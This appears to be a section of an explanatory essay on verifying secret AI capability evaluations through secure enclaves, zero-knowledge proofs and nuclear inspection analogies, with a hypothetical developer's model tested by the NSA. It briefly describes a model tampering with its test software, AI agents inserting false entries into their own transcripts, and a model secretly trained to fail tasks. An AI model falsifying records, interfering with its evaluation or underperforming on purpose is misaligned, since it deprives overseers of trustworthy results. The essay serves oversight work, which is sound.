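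*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic, Britain's AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for sharing private data. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret test. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the code and approving it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal missed the main goal, because neither side had a real secret to protect.

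Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on both sides in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The report gives no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as particularly important uses of the method.

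Each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues would allow this if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The NSA could protect its scoring methods this way. In the Gemini test, however, Google couldn't follow the rule for all of its code because rewriting the software would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI went ahead with the test knowing this.

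An enclave still requires its users to trust several parties:

| Trusted party | What it could do if it were dishonest or careless | In the Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Let someone forge an attestation | Intel and Nvidia |
| Owner of the building | Attach equipment that steals the chip's keys | Google |
| Service that checks the attestation | Approve the wrong software | Google |
| Author of code the other side can't read | Copy the test questions out | Google |

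Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, but here the provider also owned the model, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing more than "double-blind" suggests.

SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. With stolen keys, an attacker could also run an AI model without Nvidia's protections while making it appear protected. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so neither Harrow nor the NSA would want the enclave at the other's headquarters. They could put it in a locked room at an Energy Department laboratory, with both sides' seals on the door.

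### The running cost of an enclave

Cost used to be a serious objection to running audits in enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran three standard benchmarks in Amazon enclaves that had ordinary processors and no AI chips. To fit Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, they compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an AI chip without an enclave. The slower processors alone raised the cost to $2.61, and the enclave more than doubled that. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full version, so a developer could fairly object that the audit had tested a weaker model than the one it sells.

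AI chips with built-in enclaves have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that well-configured enclaves slowed models by about 1% to 3%, although some standard software slowed them by 30% to 40%. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four of Nvidia's B200 chips. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not test whether the protection holds. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports small slowdowns of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

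Model size is also less of a limit now. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the lack of support for several chips at once the central limitation. Asad and Grunseid used up to eight chips at once. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would fill 13 H100s but fit on one machine with eight B200s, which has 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory. A model too large for that machine would need several, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how well enclaves work across multiple machines.

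The bigger gap is that the published experiments sent prompts to a model and collected its answers, whereas a hacking test lets the model run commands on a simulated network for hours. The network would have to go inside the enclave, or the enclave would need a tightly controlled connection to it. Either way, both sides would have much more software to read and trust.

A model might also interfere with the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave would halt if a model altered the software testing it. But an attestation, as Asad and Grunseid describe it, covers the software loaded at launch, so someone would have to build a check that continues during the run. Such a check would be worth building because OpenAI's agents inserted false entries into their own transcripts this summer. NIST's research collaboration with OpenMined on secure evaluations could let the government's civilian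 testers work on these problems before anyone puts a classified task in an enclave.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. The curve arithmetic in Dual EC provides a simple example. Suppose someone claims to know the back-door number d, for which P = dQ, but won't disclose it:

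1. The claimant picks a random number r and publishes R = rQ.
2. A sceptic picks a random number c.
3. The claimant replies with z = r + cd.
4. The sceptic checks that zQ = R + cP.

If d is 5, r is 7 and c is 3, the reply is 22, and 22Q equals 7Q + 3(5Q). The sceptic can't work out d from the reply without knowing r. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the size of the reply reveals nothing about d. A claimant who didn't know d could cheat only by guessing c in advance.

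A proof about a model's score covers billions of calculations instead of one. Harrow would commit to its weights, and software would turn the model's arithmetic into equations and produce a proof that those weights gave the stated result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed this for benchmark scores. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, the auditor sees the model's general design, the test data and the result, but not the weights.

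The NSA's tasks would also have to stay hidden. In principle, a laboratory that held both the model and the test could prove that the model scored above a threshold on the test, and that the model, test and threshold each matched a published hash. It wouldn't have to reveal anything else, and the public could check the proof without a security clearance.

Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes. One of the best systems for longer answers can prove 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. If Harrow-4 writes a million tokens in one hacking attempt, the proof would take four days at 174 tokens a minute. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each would take about five and a half years, or 30 days on 67 machines. That might be affordable, but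 Harrow-4 is probably far larger than the models in these experiments, and the proof would also have to cover how the simulated network responded.

Researchers have reached larger models by giving something up:

- *Sable* (2026) proves exact results for a model with 32 billion parameters, but its zero-knowledge mode doesn't exist yet, so the proofs might leak information about the weights.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles 70 billion parameters by dividing the calculation into 163 chunks and proving only five, three of them chosen at random. If someone had falsified one chunk, three random picks would have had about a 2% chance of finding it. The run also allowed the model no more than eight tokens of text.
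- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the values from each step of the calculation into a hash tree and opens a few of them. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas an earlier zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. But each check discloses some of the weights, which Harrow would not accept for long.

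For now, an enclave is the more practical way to run a whole test, but zero-knowledge proofs are already fast enough to compare two hidden numbers. The NSA could commit to Harrow-4's score and the threshold, then prove in under a second which was higher without revealing either. This wouldn't show that the score was genuine, but if the director designated a model whose score was below the threshold, everyone would know.

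### How inspectors check a nuclear warhead

Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know the warhead is real, but the country can't let them study its design. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required a simple version of this check. American inspectors measured neutrons from closed Soviet missile canisters to make sure each held a permitted missile with one warhead and not a banned one with three.

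From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed a more discreet method, the information barrier. A detector measures the object's radiation inside a closed box, and a simple computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspectors see only a green or red light. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together.

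The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the box, while the host worries that it will leak secrets. One answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Harrow and the NSA could do the same with servers. Warhead inspectors have an advantage over Harrow, though, because they know what the box is designed to detect.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge version that needs no computer to hide the readings. The inspectors fire neutrons through an object and count how many reach each detector behind it. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with an agreed total minus the count a genuine warhead would produce there. Suppose the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. The host loads them with 700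 and 300, so both finish at about 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector finishes at 1,150. Chance alone would usually shift the count by only about 32, so the inspectors would notice the difference.

The host could try to load the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the inspectors require the host to prepare two sets, then choose at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead they already accept as genuine. A doctored set has a one-in-two chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, a cheat would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and colleagues showed that the physics works, using blocks of steel and aluminium instead of warheads. No treaty is known to have relied on the method.

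The comparison is reliable only if the warhead used as the reference is genuine. Inspectors could take it from a randomly chosen missile on duty, because a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defense. Someone inspecting an AI model could likewise take it from the servers that customers use instead of accepting a copy that Harrow has prepared.

### When a verified score is still misleading

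If six of the NSA's 50 tasks are impossible, a commitment shows that every developer faced the same six impossible tasks. An enclave or a proof would confirm the scores, but they would still understate what the models can do. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum", because a reader who knows nothing about the questions can't tell what a high score means. Somebody still has to read the tasks and compare them with what real attackers do.

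A correct score can also understate a model's abilities. If the testers stop Harrow-4 after 12 hours, or give it poor software tools, the proof covers only what it did under those conditions. If Harrow has secretly trained the model to fail five tasks, the enclave will report 24 instead of 29. Testers might find the other five by trying to draw out hidden abilities, or an investigator might find them by reading the company's training records.

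Customers might also receive a different model from the one the NSA tested. To detect this, Schnabl and colleagues designed a further check in which the developer also runs its public service in enclaves, and each answer comes with an attestation that the model behind it has the same hash as the audited one. The hash would have to cover Harrow's filters as well.

The check might be practical at a slowdown of 1% to 3%, but customers can't yet get it from the largest developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service, and that Google does not offer it to customers who use Gemini through its cloud platform. Until these companies offer it, an auditor has to compare the hash in the NSA's report with the company's deployment records, which can be incomplete, as Harrow's log was when it omitted three customers.
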